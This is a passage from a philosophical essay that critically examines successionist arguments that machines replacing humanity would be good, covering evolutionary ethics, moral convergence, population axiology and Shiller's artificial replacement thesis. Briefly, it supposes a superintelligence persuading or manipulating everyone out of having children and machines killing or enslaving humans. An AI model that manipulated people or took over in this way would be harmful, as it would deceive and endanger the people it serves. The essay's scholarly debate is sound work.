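T. H. Huxley, the biologist who did most to defend Darwin in public, gave the classic reply to evolutionary ethics in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that humans evolved through a struggle for existence, which he called part of the cosmic process. But he argued that social progress means restraining this process at every step, so that the people who survive are the ethically best rather than the fittest.

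His argument depends on what "fittest" means. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* repeats his example of a new ice age, in which the fittest plants would be ever more stunted and humble. In the 1894 introduction to *Evolution and Ethics*, he writes that the survivors of a struggle are the best adapted to their conditions and "in that respect, and only in that respect, the fittest". *Jungle versus Garden* quotes an 1890 note, apparently his, according to which selection can even work towards degradation, as it has in some parasites.

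Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on "combating" the cosmic process. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, Stephen feared that such a small part of the universe would lose a fight with the whole. His worry about whether morality will survive is fair, but losing would not show that morality was mistaken.

The philosopher John Dewey objected to the idea that morality fights nature. In his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), he argued that the conditions humans have to fit include society, with its customs and ideals. Kindness can therefore be part of fitness. This makes morality less of a rebellion against nature, but it also makes "the will of the universe" useless as a guide, because people who pass laws against dangerous AI are as much a product of physics as people who build it.

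David Hume argued in 1740 that premises about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. "Machines will outcompete humans, so people ought to help them" therefore needs another premise, such as "people ought to help whatever will win". Stated explicitly, that premise is hard to believe, because it implies that people ought to help the fungus too.

Moore objected that "good" does not mean "more evolved". If it did, asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, but people can understand the question and disagree about the answer. Moore thought the same would be true of any natural property proposed as the meaning of "good", and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

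Naturalists about value, who think goodness is part of the natural world, have a strong reply. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. In 1700 people could sensibly ask what water was made of, and many thought it was an element, but it was already H₂O. "Good" might likewise refer to some natural property that people have to discover. If so, the premise Hume asked for could be a discovery of this kind.

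This reply saves naturalism but gives little support to e/acc. Chemists identified water with H₂O because this explained how the liquid in rivers and wells behaves. A theory of goodness likewise has to fit most of the clearest cases, such as relieving pain or rescuing a drowning child. The theory that goodness is what evolution favours fits them badly, since evolution has favoured parasites and lions that kill cubs. The theory that goodness is what makes the lives of conscious beings go well fits them much better, and on that theory a machine victory would be good only if it made such lives go well.

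### Morality as an adaptation to small groups

Another argument is that the origins of human morality discredit it. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where people who shared food, looked after relatives and punished cheats did better than people who didn't. Natural selection therefore gave humans a sense of fairness and duty, whether or not anything is really fair or right. Machines would operate in very different conditions, so on this view they would have no reason to respect human morality.

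An evolved belief can still be true. If three lions walked into a cave and two walked out, an ancestor who believed the cave was empty could have walked in and been killed. Subtracting correctly helped people survive because one lion really was still inside. So the argument needs to show that moral beliefs would have been just as useful if they had been false.

The philosopher Sharon Street tried to show something like this in 2006. Her target was realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or wants. She assumes that selection has had a great influence on what people value, and asks how this influence relates to the truths that realists believe in. Realists face a dilemma:

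- If there is no relation, people's values could match the truth only by luck. Street compares this to letting the wind and tides steer your boat and hoping to reach Bermuda. If selection had settled 20 yes-or-no moral questions at random, the chance that it got them all right would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.
- If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to say that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. But a simpler explanation is available. People who felt they ought to feed their children had more surviving children, and this would be so whether or not the feeling was true.

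Realists have replied that selection may have pushed people towards things that really are good, such as survival and health. Street thinks this begs the question, because it uses evolved values to check evolved values. Realists answer that people also have to rely on their senses to check their senses.

Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of beings who value things. She does not conclude that nothing matters. If she is right, human concerns do not need a justification independent of anyone's attitudes, so being outcompeted could not deprive them of one.

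A machine successor's values would have origins no less doubtful than those of human values. If competition between firms shaped them, they would be whatever values helped its design to sell. If it learned them from people, as language models do, any argument that discredited human values would discredit its values too. Estep points out that developers train these models on text full of human values, and compares the process to inheriting what one's ancestors learned.

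A successionist also can't easily exempt the universal standpoint from this argument. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued that it is exempt, since caring equally about strangers would hardly have helped anyone pass on their genes. They may well have shown that impartiality comes from reason. But impartiality only requires us to give everyone's interests equal weight, and we still need to know what is good or bad for them. Aversion to pain is one of the clearest products of natural selection, and if that origin discredits the belief that pain is bad, an impartial judge has no grounds for counting suffering as bad.

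The argument from origins is more convincing against a single moral concern than against all of them. Someone may notice that she cares more about a child who falls into a nearby pond than about one who is starving abroad, suspect that this is a relic of village life, and decide to give more to charity. She can correct one moral concern this way because she still trusts another, her belief that children's deaths are bad. To reject all her moral concerns at once, she would need some other basis.

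### Whether greater intelligence would discover better morals

Machines that surpass us in science might also surpass us in ethics, and see human morality as mistaken, much as we see the theory that bad air causes illness. If so, their victory would be indirect evidence against human moral concerns, because the intelligence that helped them win would also have helped them find the truth about ethics.

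The argument that being outcompeted by machines would make human moral concerns obsolete depends on four assumptions: there are moral truths that do not depend on human attitudes, intelligence reveals them, minds that learn them act on them, and they conflict with human concerns. Someone could accept the first three and still expect a superintelligence to confirm that kindness is right.

The case for convergence is perhaps most persuasive when it begins with pain. According to this argument, a mind that fully understood what agony is like would see that it is bad. It would also see no relevant difference between its own agony and anyone else's, and so would have a reason to prevent both. People in many countries came to reject slavery after long argument, which is some support for convergence.

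Opponents appeal to the orthogonality thesis, a term of Bostrom's for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In a standard model of rational choice, an agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a)·U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Greater intelligence gives the agent better estimates of P and helps it think of more actions, but it does not determine U. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the scores that a chess program gives to positions, the same search that found strong moves will find moves that lose.

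The thesis can be true even if moral truths exist. A machine might know all of them and not be moved to act on them, just as some criminals seem to know that what they do is wrong and do it anyway. Understanding pain need not make a machine want to prevent it either, since a torturer needs that same understanding to inflict pain effectively.

The thesis, however, is only about what is possible. Estep notes that several researchers have challenged it, arguing that some final goals are incompatible with high intelligence. Current language models have no separate component that holds their values, so improving their abilities may also change their values. Learning can change people's goals too. A missionary devoted to saving souls who stops believing in souls has to find another goal or decide what he had really cared about. Goals may therefore depend partly on intelligence, even if intelligent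 minds don't all end up with the same ones.

Land rejects orthogonality for another reason. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot predict. Land suggests that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to doing right. But Gandhi could instead take a small dose, write down his reasons for any change in his values, and let friends who had not taken the pill examine them. If the pill made him cruel and he could not give a reason his friends could follow, they would suspect that the cruelty was a side effect.

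Land also expects minds devoted to improving their own intelligence to outcompete all others. This would also produce agreement, but by eliminating the minds that disagree. If every surviving machine sought more computing power because the rest had gone bankrupt, their agreement would not be evidence that computing power is what matters.

Experiments could help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could train systems with different values, make them increasingly capable, give them more time to reason, and see whether their disagreements shrink. Ideally the training text would contain little moral discussion, because models trained on the same books may agree for that reason alone. Existing evidence is much weaker. The uneven spread of AI supremacy in the mind-virus experiments suggests that developers' choices influence a model's values, but it is only weak evidence of what far more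 capable minds would conclude.

If a superintelligence announced that human morality was mistaken, people would have to decide whether to believe it. They can check a mathematical proof line by line, even one they could never have found, but they can check a moral argument only against moral judgements they already trust. When British abolitionists asked on behalf of the slave, "Am I not a man and a brother?", the question worked because readers already cared about men and brothers. A machine could likewise correct human morality by showing people what some of their own concerns imply. If it rejected all of those concerns at once, people could not tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or malfunctioned.

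## What it means to judge an outcome from a universal standpoint

If winning doesn't make the machines right, successionists need another way to judge the result. Sutton asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe, a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who meant something more modest by it.

### Sidgwick and Nagel

*The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick 1907, first published in 1874) starts from prudence. A sensible person does not prefer a small pleasure today to a greater one next year merely because it comes sooner. She treats her good as a whole made up of parts at different times. Sidgwick thinks of universal good in the same way, as a whole made up of the good of every being that can feel. He finds two principles self-evident. The first is that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe",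 unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. The second is that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not only at her own part of it.

Sidgwick's apologetic aside suggests that he meant the phrase as a figure of speech. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Point of View of the Universe* takes it to mean the impartial moral point of view. Sidgwick also warned that people who base ethics on Nature or God's will are liable to confuse "what is" with "what ought to be". He would presumably have worried about e/acc's "will of the universe" for the same reason.

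He held that the general happiness may be greater if people often act from motives other than concern for the universe as a whole, and that each person should mostly look after a limited number of others. The universal standpoint is his standard for judging what people do, so a mother can meet it by caring for her children, even if she never thinks about it.

Sidgwick could not reconcile the duty to promote everyone's happiness with the claim that each person should pursue their own, and he doubted that anyone could. He called this problem the "dualism of practical reason" (Hampton 2023, *Henry Sidgwick*). De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014), in *The point of view of the universe*, defend his standpoint along with hedonistic utilitarianism, on which pleasure and pain are all that ultimately matters. They try to resolve the dualism by arguing that evolution discredits self-interest but not impartiality.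 Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, replies that the belief that suffering is bad is just as open to this argument, and that any defence that saved it would save partial concerns too.

Thomas Nagel reached a similar standpoint in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by asking what is left when a person steps back from being anyone in particular. He imagines two patients in a burn ward. One hopes they will both get morphine, but the other can't see why he should care about someone else's pain, unless the groaning bothers him. Nagel finds this very odd. He argues that the pain is still dreadful when the patient sets aside the fact that it is his, so anyone has a reason to want it to stop.

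But Nagel doesn't think that every reason remains a reason when we step back from our own point of view. A man who longs to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to train, but strangers have little or no reason to help him get there. Nagel doesn't dismiss such personal reasons as mistakes, so one can accept the view from nowhere and still deny that it settles what everyone should do.

### Three claims about the universal standpoint

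People who talk about the universe's point of view may be making any of three claims.

- Cosmic concern: the universe itself cares which outcome occurs. Example: a god or a purpose in nature prefers a galaxy full of minds.
- Equal weight: the same amount of good counts the same whoever has it. Example: an hour of toothache is as bad in a stranger as in a friend.
- Independent ranking: some outcomes are better than others whatever anyone thinks or wants. Example: a world of torture would be worse than a world of contentment even if everybody approved of torture.

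A person can accept either of these claims without the other. Someone who believes in an independent ranking might think that human joy counts double in it, and so reject equal weight. Someone else might give everyone's good equal weight out of personal commitment, without believing that any ranking exists apart from people's attitudes.

The case for replacing humanity with machines doesn't depend on the universe caring what happens. Even if the universe wanted everyone to be in pain, nobody would have to conclude that pain was good. Likewise, if machines could be happy, their happiness would be worth just as much in a universe that was indifferent to it.

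The successionist argument for replacing humanity with machines needs equal happiness to count equally, whether it is human or machine. Otherwise a judge could agree that the machines would be happier and still choose humanity, by counting each human's happiness many times over. The argument also needs a ranking of outcomes that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, or at least one that every clear thinker would arrive at. Without that, a successionist who calls the machines' world better is reporting his own preference, and a person who prefers humanity has made no mistake.

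### Two worlds

Suppose world H contains 10 billion humans, each with a future welfare of 60. World M contains no humans but 100 billion machine minds, each with a future welfare of 80. A welfare of zero means that a life is no better for the one who lives it than no life at all. These figures assume that machines can have welfare, which is a separate dispute.

To compare the two worlds, a judge needs an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The main theories differ in what they count toward an outcome's value.

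- Total: an outcome is better if the sum of everyone's welfare is greater. This sum is n × w̄, where n is the number of individuals and w̄ their average welfare.
- Average: an outcome is better if w̄ is greater, whatever n is.
- Person-affecting: an outcome is better only if it is better for individuals who exist anyway, so only their gains and losses count.
- Perfectionist: an outcome is better if it contains more excellence, such as knowledge, art or great achievement, whether or not anyone enjoys it.

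| Axiology | World H | World M | Better world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 600 billion | 8,000 billion | M |
| Average | 60 | 80 | M |
| Person-affecting, if the machines kill everyone in H | nobody loses | humans lose 600 billion | H |
| Perfectionist | depends on what the humans do | depends on what the machines do | the figures do not say |

On the total view, M is better unless a judge counts human welfare more than 13 times as heavily as machine welfare. Sidgwick held the total view, and thought that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. But on this view M would be better even if each machine had welfare of only 7, because 100 billion such lives come to 700 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the extreme version of this result, in which a large enough population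 with lives barely worth living is better than any smaller population of very happy people.

The average view avoids that result but has other strange ones. On this view, a world with a single machine at 81 would be better than both H and M. Adding 10 billion people at 50 to H would make it worse by lowering the average to 55, although all of the newcomers might be glad to be alive. The two views rank H and M in opposite orders if each machine in M has welfare of 50, since M then has the larger total (5,000 billion) and H the larger average.

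The person-affecting answer depends on how the change happens. If the machines kill everyone, each person loses 60, and the machines' happiness does not offset this because they would not otherwise have existed. If people instead live out their lives as before, have no children, and leave the planet to the machines, nobody who exists either way loses anything, so on this view the change is no worse than carrying on. If the machines also cured enough diseases to give each living person an extra 5, the change would be an improvement of 50 billion.

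Critics of the person-affecting view point to the non-identity problem. Suppose a government chooses between two energy policies. Couples would meet and conceive at different times under each policy, so after a century or two, nobody alive under one would have existed under the other. If people then have a welfare level of 60 under one policy and 20 under the other, the worse policy harms none of the people at 20, because they would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, choosing that policy is therefore not wrong, which most people find hard to accept.

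A perfectionist's judgment would depend on what the machines do. If all 100 billion enjoy the same simple bliss, she may prefer H, where people write novels and raise families at only 60. If the machines do mathematics and music far beyond human powers, she may prefer M.

### Why impartiality does not choose between them

An axiology passes one exact test of impartiality if an outcome becomes neither better nor worse when two individuals swap their levels of welfare. The total and average views both pass. The person-affecting view also passes if the swap is between people who exist anyway, and it doesn't favour humans as such. On that view, if M already existed, killing its machines to make room for humans would count as a loss of 8,000 billion in welfare for the machines, while the happiness of the new humans would not count. Even a perfectionist can be impartial, by valuing a proof equally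 whoever finds it.

Sidgwick said that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. On this principle, future machines would count as much as present humans, but the total view doesn't follow from that alone. The principle concerns when someone lives, whereas the judge has to decide whether the 100 billion machines will live at all. An impartial person could believe that a happy life is worth just as much in any century without believing that it is good to create more happy lives. Sidgwick reached the total view by adding the idea that universal good is a quantity whose parts anyone can sum.

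The sum also leaves open how welfare should be distributed. If half of the machines in M had 160 and the other half had nothing, neither the total nor the average would change. Sidgwick noticed this gap and thought utilitarians should fill it by preferring equality when the totals are the same.

Impartiality alone does not justify replacing humanity. A successionist also has to defend a theory of value that counts the happiness of beings who would not otherwise exist, and to show why total or average happiness should outweigh what existing people lose.

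### Korsgaard on what is good for someone

Some philosophers object to the universal standpoint itself. Christine Korsgaard writes in *Fellow Creatures* that "all importance is tethered". In her 2022 summary of the book, *Précis of fellow creatures*, she says that everything good must be good for someone, and that there is no point of view from which anyone could plausibly rank the individuals for whom things are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* lists Richard Kraut as another defender of the first of these claims.

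Korsgaard (2025) argues in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* that goodness is a relation, not a property that things have in themselves. A carrot is good for a rabbit because it meets the rabbit's nutritional needs. If carrots were good in themselves, and an animal benefited simply by having a good thing, a carrot would be just as good for a cat.

Korsgaard imagines one world with a well-fed, peaceful population and another whose crowded inhabitants fight over food and water. If the two worlds have no inhabitants in common, there is nobody for whom one is better than the other. She concludes that they cannot be compared when considered simply as two imaginary worlds. The same would be true of H and M, whatever their totals.

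Korsgaard also rejects adding up happiness across people. Suppose Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness, and giving Bella some of Adam's chocolate would leave him with 5 and her with 9. The total would rise from 12 to 14, but Korsgaard asks for whom this is better. It is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and there is no combined person who enjoys the extra 2.

The obvious reply is that we can add things up even when each is defined by its relation to someone. Every debt is owed to someone, yet a bank can total its customers' debts to different lenders. Korsgaard could answer that such a total is only a number, and that nobody has a reason to increase an amount of good that is good for no one in particular. The dispute is then about whether a larger total can give anyone a reason to act, and showing that the total can be calculated doesn't settle that.

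Refusing to add can also lead to more deaths in ordinary cases. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or five others. Korsgaard sides with the philosopher John Taurek, who would rather toss a coin and give each of the six an even chance. On average, three people die if the rescuer tosses a coin, while one dies if the rescuer saves the five. If the six could choose a policy before learning which group they would be in, saving the larger group would give each a five-in-six chance of survival, and the coin would give each a one-in-two chance. Korsgaard thinks that adding up lives in this way treats people as interchangeable, but many people find tossing a coin harder to accept than adding up lives.

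She does allow one comparison between worlds. *On Having a Good* (2014) considers the intuition that a world of happy people and animals is better than a world of different, miserable ones. In the 2025 chapters, she responds by imagining a choice of which world to create. A creator would owe it to "whoever gets created" to make their world as good as possible. She treats the non-identity problem the same way, arguing that parents can have duties to their future child before anyone knows which child it will be.

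A successionist could make some use of this. If humanity had already died out, and some surviving machine could populate the planet with either humans at 60 or machines at 80, Korsgaard's principle would seem to favour the machines. Only the 80 would count in their favour, since she doesn't think that having 100 billion of them adds anything. But she writes that destroying a miserable world and replacing it with a happy one with new inhabitants would "not be better for anyone", and many people would die sooner than they otherwise would have.

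### If value depends on valuers

Street's view that value depends on the attitudes of beings who value things challenges the independent ranking more directly. Most valuers in H would presumably prefer H, while the machines in M might prefer M. If nothing beyond these attitudes makes either world better, an impartial judge has no further fact to discover about which is better.

This would not prevent people from judging a world they will never see. Someone who makes a will cares now about what happens after her death, and a person today can likewise hope that future machines will not suffer. It also would not refute a successionist who sincerely prefers M. But he could no longer tell people who prefer H that they have overlooked something, unless he could show that their own values, applied consistently, also favour M.

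Korsgaard tries to make an argument of this kind for equal concern. According to a 2019 review of her book in The New York Review of Books, she borrows from Immanuel Kant the idea that people cannot act rationally without treating their own ends as worth pursuing. They value themselves partly as animals, for whom food and freedom from pain are good. Things can be good or bad for other animals too, so people must also treat the good of those animals as mattering. If this argument works, she can defend something close to equal weight without an impersonal ranking of worlds. It would give conscious machines a claim to moral concern, but not a claim to replace anyone.

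The review also describes a harder version of the view that value depends on valuers, in which morality rests only on the interests and feelings of those it binds. Korsgaard points out that if this were true, rational beings who had no sympathy for humans and were too powerful to fear them could kill or enslave people without doing anything wrong. Under this view, a successionist could not claim that a machine takeover was impartially good, but the takeover's human victims could not claim that the machines had wronged them either.

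### Williams on the cosmic point of view

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, denies that there is a cosmic point of view. He thinks people who find human activities absurd because the universe is so large have confused failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test. He cites with approval the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who said that he was less impressed by the size of the universe than some of his friends were. De Garis's Cosmists, who find human concerns petty beside a trillion trillion stars, seem to be impressed by size in the way Ramsey's friends were.

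This is a good argument against cosmic concern, but Williams also rejects the idea that it could be "simply better" for one kind of creature to flourish than another. He regards that idea as left over from a time when people believed the universe was watching them. In his view, the fact that human beings matter to us is enough to explain why we treat them specially.

A defender of the universal standpoint can answer that one outcome can be better than another even if nobody is there to judge, just as Everest was higher than Mont Blanc before anyone measured either. Williams would presumably say that "better" is unlike "higher", because nobody can explain what would make one outcome better apart from someone's concerns. In the case of Nagel's patient, a possible explanation is what the pain is like for the person who has it. But even if that makes pain bad from any standpoint, a judge would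 still have to work out how to weigh one being's pain against another's joy, and whether to create new beings at all.

Williams also argues against the Ideal Observer, an imaginary judge who knows everything and, in the version he attacks, takes on all the suffering in the world equally. He says this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it, even for a moment, would destroy the planet if they could. The argument succeeds against an observer who registers only suffering. But Sidgwick's standpoint counts happiness too, so an observer looking at H would also take on the lives of 10 billion people who are, on balance, well off.

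In a separate essay, *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) objects to the gap between Sidgwick's detached theorist and the loyalties that make people who they are. A father cannot easily regard his love for his daughter as a means of increasing total happiness and go on loving her in the same way. Sidgwick's distinction between a standard and a motive is meant to address this, but it requires people to judge their lives by a standard they must often forget. This is a stronger objection to living by the universal standpoint than to using it occasionally to compare outcomes.

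### What opponents of replacement lose without it

Rejecting the universal standpoint to avoid the conclusion that M is better than H would also remove support for the most familiar impartial case against extinction. The total view counts the welfare of the people who would have existed if humanity had survived. If humanity could have gone on for another thousand generations like H, its extinction would mean losing 600,000 billion units of welfare, far more than the loss from the deaths of the last generation alone.

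If M cannot be better than H because there is nobody for whom it is better, then H's future generations cannot make it better than an empty planet, since nobody on the empty planet would be missing out. If everyone alive today chose to have no children and lived just as happily without them, nobody would be worse off.

The New York Review of Books quotes Korsgaard accepting something close to this about other animals. She denies that species have intrinsic value, and holds that the loss of one matters when it harms the remaining creatures. People who agree with her can still object to being killed, want grandchildren, or want the projects they care about to continue. These are reasons for people to keep humanity going, but a judge with no stake in the matter would not have to share them.

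## The moral argument for deliberately replacing humanity

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that people should arrange their own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can have the planet's resources. This goes further than ranking a world of machines above a human one, since someone could think the machine world better without recommending that anyone bring it about. Shiller doesn't predict that machines will outcompete anyone, and his argument would apply even if people could keep machines under control forever.

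1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose.
2. They will find it fairly easy to leave out humanity's vices and frailties.
3. Such beings would therefore live much better lives than humans do, and would need fewer resources.
4. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so at comparatively low cost to themselves, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
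5. Replacing humanity would cost the people now alive comparatively little.

Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, people should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to creating and sustaining them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller takes the first two steps for granted. The morally relevant traits include consciousness, happiness, creativity, love and free will (in whatever sense humans have it). Consciousness is the most controversial of these, and he argues for it only briefly. If neurons produce all human behaviour, and engineers can reproduce what neurons do, then the right arrangement of artificial neurons would behave just as people do, and it would be hard to deny that it had experiences. Most of the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought computers with subjective experience are possible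 in principle. But Shiller's argument also requires that designers be able to choose what a mind is like.

Shiller points out that evolution promoted our ancestors' survival, not their well-being. It left people with ageing bodies, desires they cannot fulfil, and a tendency to be cruel and prejudiced. An engineer who chose each trait of a new mind could omit all of these. Developers of today's language models have much less control because they train them on human writing, including its lies and prejudices, and then correct the faults they notice. Competition among humanity's successors could also bring vices back if selfish machines gained resources faster than kind ones.

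### Future generations and the non-identity problem

Most people think it is wrong to enrich themselves by ruining the world for their descendants, but the non-identity problem makes it hard to say whom this wrongs. In the earlier example of two energy policies, the people left at 20 instead of 60 would never have existed under the better policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the difficulty to several plausible but conflicting beliefs, including the belief that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for someone who exists or will exist.

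Shiller gives up that belief because he thinks it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for economic gain, even if the victims owed their existence to that decision. He proposes the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: people should not improve their own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if their choice changes who will exist. He then argues that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle, because nobody can justify treating the two differently.

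### Whether failing to improve the future is like harming it

Someone might try to separate the two principles by distinguishing doing from allowing. Burning coal makes the planet hotter, while declining to build better beings allows the future to be less good than it could be. Shiller finds this distinction suspect. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because of another distinction, between harm people intend and harm they only foresee, and neither of his principles involves intentions.

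Another suggestion is that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it. But the people at 20 under the worse energy policy were never at 60, so that policy did not lower anyone's well-being. Shiller concludes that a rule against lowering future people's well-being can only mean not choosing a lower level when a higher one is available. That rule would also count against choosing 60 when 80 is available.

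This works only if 60 and 80 are simply two options to choose between. If people instead compare each option with what would happen anyway, going from 60 to 20 makes the future worse and staying at 60 does not. Tearing down a city's opera house makes things worse for later residents in a way that never building one does not. Shiller replies in a footnote that it is unclear what would happen anyway when the whole shape of the future depends on what people choose. That is sometimes true, but in this case people have always had children and would go on having them unless a great many decided to stop.

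One could also hold that each generation owes the next enough for a good life, and no more. If a good life begins at a welfare level of 50, leaving people at 20 is wrong but leaving them at 60 is fine. Shiller's argument that benefits must have some weight applies to this view too. Almost every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so if only harms counted, hardly any policy would be permissible.

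These benefits must have weight, but they could help justify a harm without giving anyone a reason to produce them. For example, the fun that guests will have at a party can justify an hour of noise for the neighbours, but nobody has to hold a party.

Parfit (2017) gives Shiller some support in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, where he argues that causing someone to exist can itself benefit that person. If so, creating a machine with welfare of 80 would benefit it more than creating a human with welfare of 60 would benefit the human. This is a reason to create the machine instead, but failing to create it would not be a harm, because a machine that never exists cannot miss anything.

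Shiller also appeals to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, it doesn't matter morally that the artificial child is made of silicon. But if the principle covers any child that anyone could create, it also implies that most couples should use embryos from the healthiest strangers they can find. Many people who would choose the healthier of two of their own embryos would not accept that.

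A person can therefore condemn climate damage without accepting the Future Beneficence Principle, so Shiller's derivation of the principle is weaker than he suggests, though the principle could still be true.

### How humanity would die out

Shiller's conclusion is milder than the phrase "engineer the extinction of the human race" suggests. He claims that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but leaves open whether it is a duty. People may have a right to choose what kind of children to have, and a species that carried on might do nothing wrong. Under his proposal, people would have artificial successors instead of children, either within one generation or over several, each much smaller than the last. He rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide.

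If replacement were gradual, with each generation half the size of the last, 10 billion people would become fewer than 10,000 in 20 generations, or about 600 years. But over 99 per cent of humanity's resources would be free after seven generations, so the successors would have nearly everything centuries before the last human died.

### Imperfection, improved humans and diversity

Some people object that imperfection gives human life its depth. Shiller grants that overcoming obstacles can make a life better. But he thinks it extremely unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery, and he notes that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more. If certain failings do improve a life, designers could include them, even gambling problems or bad luck in love. Planned hardships might mean less than unplanned ones, although people value finishing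 marathons, whose difficulty is planned.

A more practical objection is that medicine and genetics could improve humans, making it unnecessary to replace them. Shiller expects building new minds to be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. He adds that even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland, so the same resources could support more artificial beings.

The point about resources depends on which theory of value we accept, although Shiller says he will not rely on any particular account of our obligations to the future. Suppose medicine raised the welfare of the 10 billion humans in world H from 60 to 80, matching the 100 billion machines in world M. The average view would then rank the two worlds equally, and only a view that gives weight to the number of happy beings, such as the total view, would still favour the machines.

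The last objection Shiller considers is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that designers could make artificial beings far more varied than humans, who mostly share the same needs and interests, and that humanity has destroyed a great deal of natural diversity. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied, and that if the species is worth preserving, a token number of humans in small communities would be enough.

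The last two replies conflict. If it is unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of diversity, it is also unfair to keep a token human population going for that reason. Shiller could answer that the humans in these communities would want children for their own reasons, but most people today also want children for their own reasons.

### The cost to people now alive

The Future Beneficence Principle supports extinction only if people could die out in relative comfort. Shiller thinks they could, because the last humans would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes less hopeful views. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that if people knew extinction was imminent, many would become despondent and lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value. David Benatar,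 who wants humanity to die out, thinks the final generation might be so miserable that creating some new people to reduce that misery would be justified. People who saw the machines as continuing their work might suffer much less than those who saw them as strangers.

The word "comparatively" in the principle also causes trouble, because any loss is comparatively small if the benefits are large enough. Suppose replacement took 10 units of welfare from each of 10 billion people. The total of 100 billion would be a serious loss, but it is only 1.25 per cent of the 8,000 billion in M. Even killing everyone, a loss of 600 billion, would be only 7.5 per cent. Shiller hopes for a perpetual utopia, whose benefits would keep growing while the loss to the living stayed the same. His ban on force protects living people, but he has to justify it separately, perhaps by appealing to a right to decide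 about one's own life.

### Who may decide

Shiller writes about what "we" should do, but humanity has no way of deciding this collectively, and some people would refuse. Torres cites estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself, ranging from 150 to 40,000. If 10 billion people were alive and only one in 100,000 kept having children, that would leave 100,000 people, who could keep the species going. Extinction without force therefore requires almost everyone to agree, and the next generation would all be children of people who did not.

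People who lost a vote on extinction would lose the chance to have children, and eventually nobody would be left to hold another vote. Majorities often decide for minorities on matters such as taxes, but people who lose those votes keep most of what matters to them and can try again at the next election.

Contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, makes this objection more precise. According to the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, extinction would not be wrong under contractualism if it did not harm the interests of anyone now alive against their will. This test permits an extinction that everyone freely chooses, but under it anyone who wants children, or whose life would become emptier without younger people, has a reason to object to a policy that others impose.

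A government could obey Shiller's ban on force and still fail this test by giving so much land and energy to machines that few people could afford children. Persuasion is harder to judge. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, and suggests that the resulting extinction need not be bad if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. But people could not easily tell whether a far more intelligent being had given them good arguments or manipulated them.

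*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes Shiller among the supporters of "digital eugenics", a term Torres borrows from the physicist Max Tegmark. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some human groups to dominate others. In Torres's account, digital eugenicists go further and want to do away with biology altogether.

The comparison with eugenics partly fits. Shiller ranks kinds of beings by how well their lives would go, and wants the lower-ranking kind to stop reproducing. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals, and give the resources it uses to artificial beings. But eugenic governments sterilised people by force, whereas Shiller defends people's freedom to have children, which Torres's article does not mention. The comparison is a good reason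 to worry about what less scrupulous officials might do with Shiller's thesis, but it does not identify a false premise in his argument.

### Creating better beings without ending humanity

Even if all five premises are true, people could create the new beings and keep some humans as well. Suppose H and M use the same resources, and the size of each population is proportional to its share. If humans keep 1 per cent of the resources, the totals are as follows.

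| World | Humans | Machines | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 10 billion | none | 600 billion |
| Humans keep 1% | 100 million | 99 billion | 7,926 billion |
| M | none | 100 billion | 8,000 billion |

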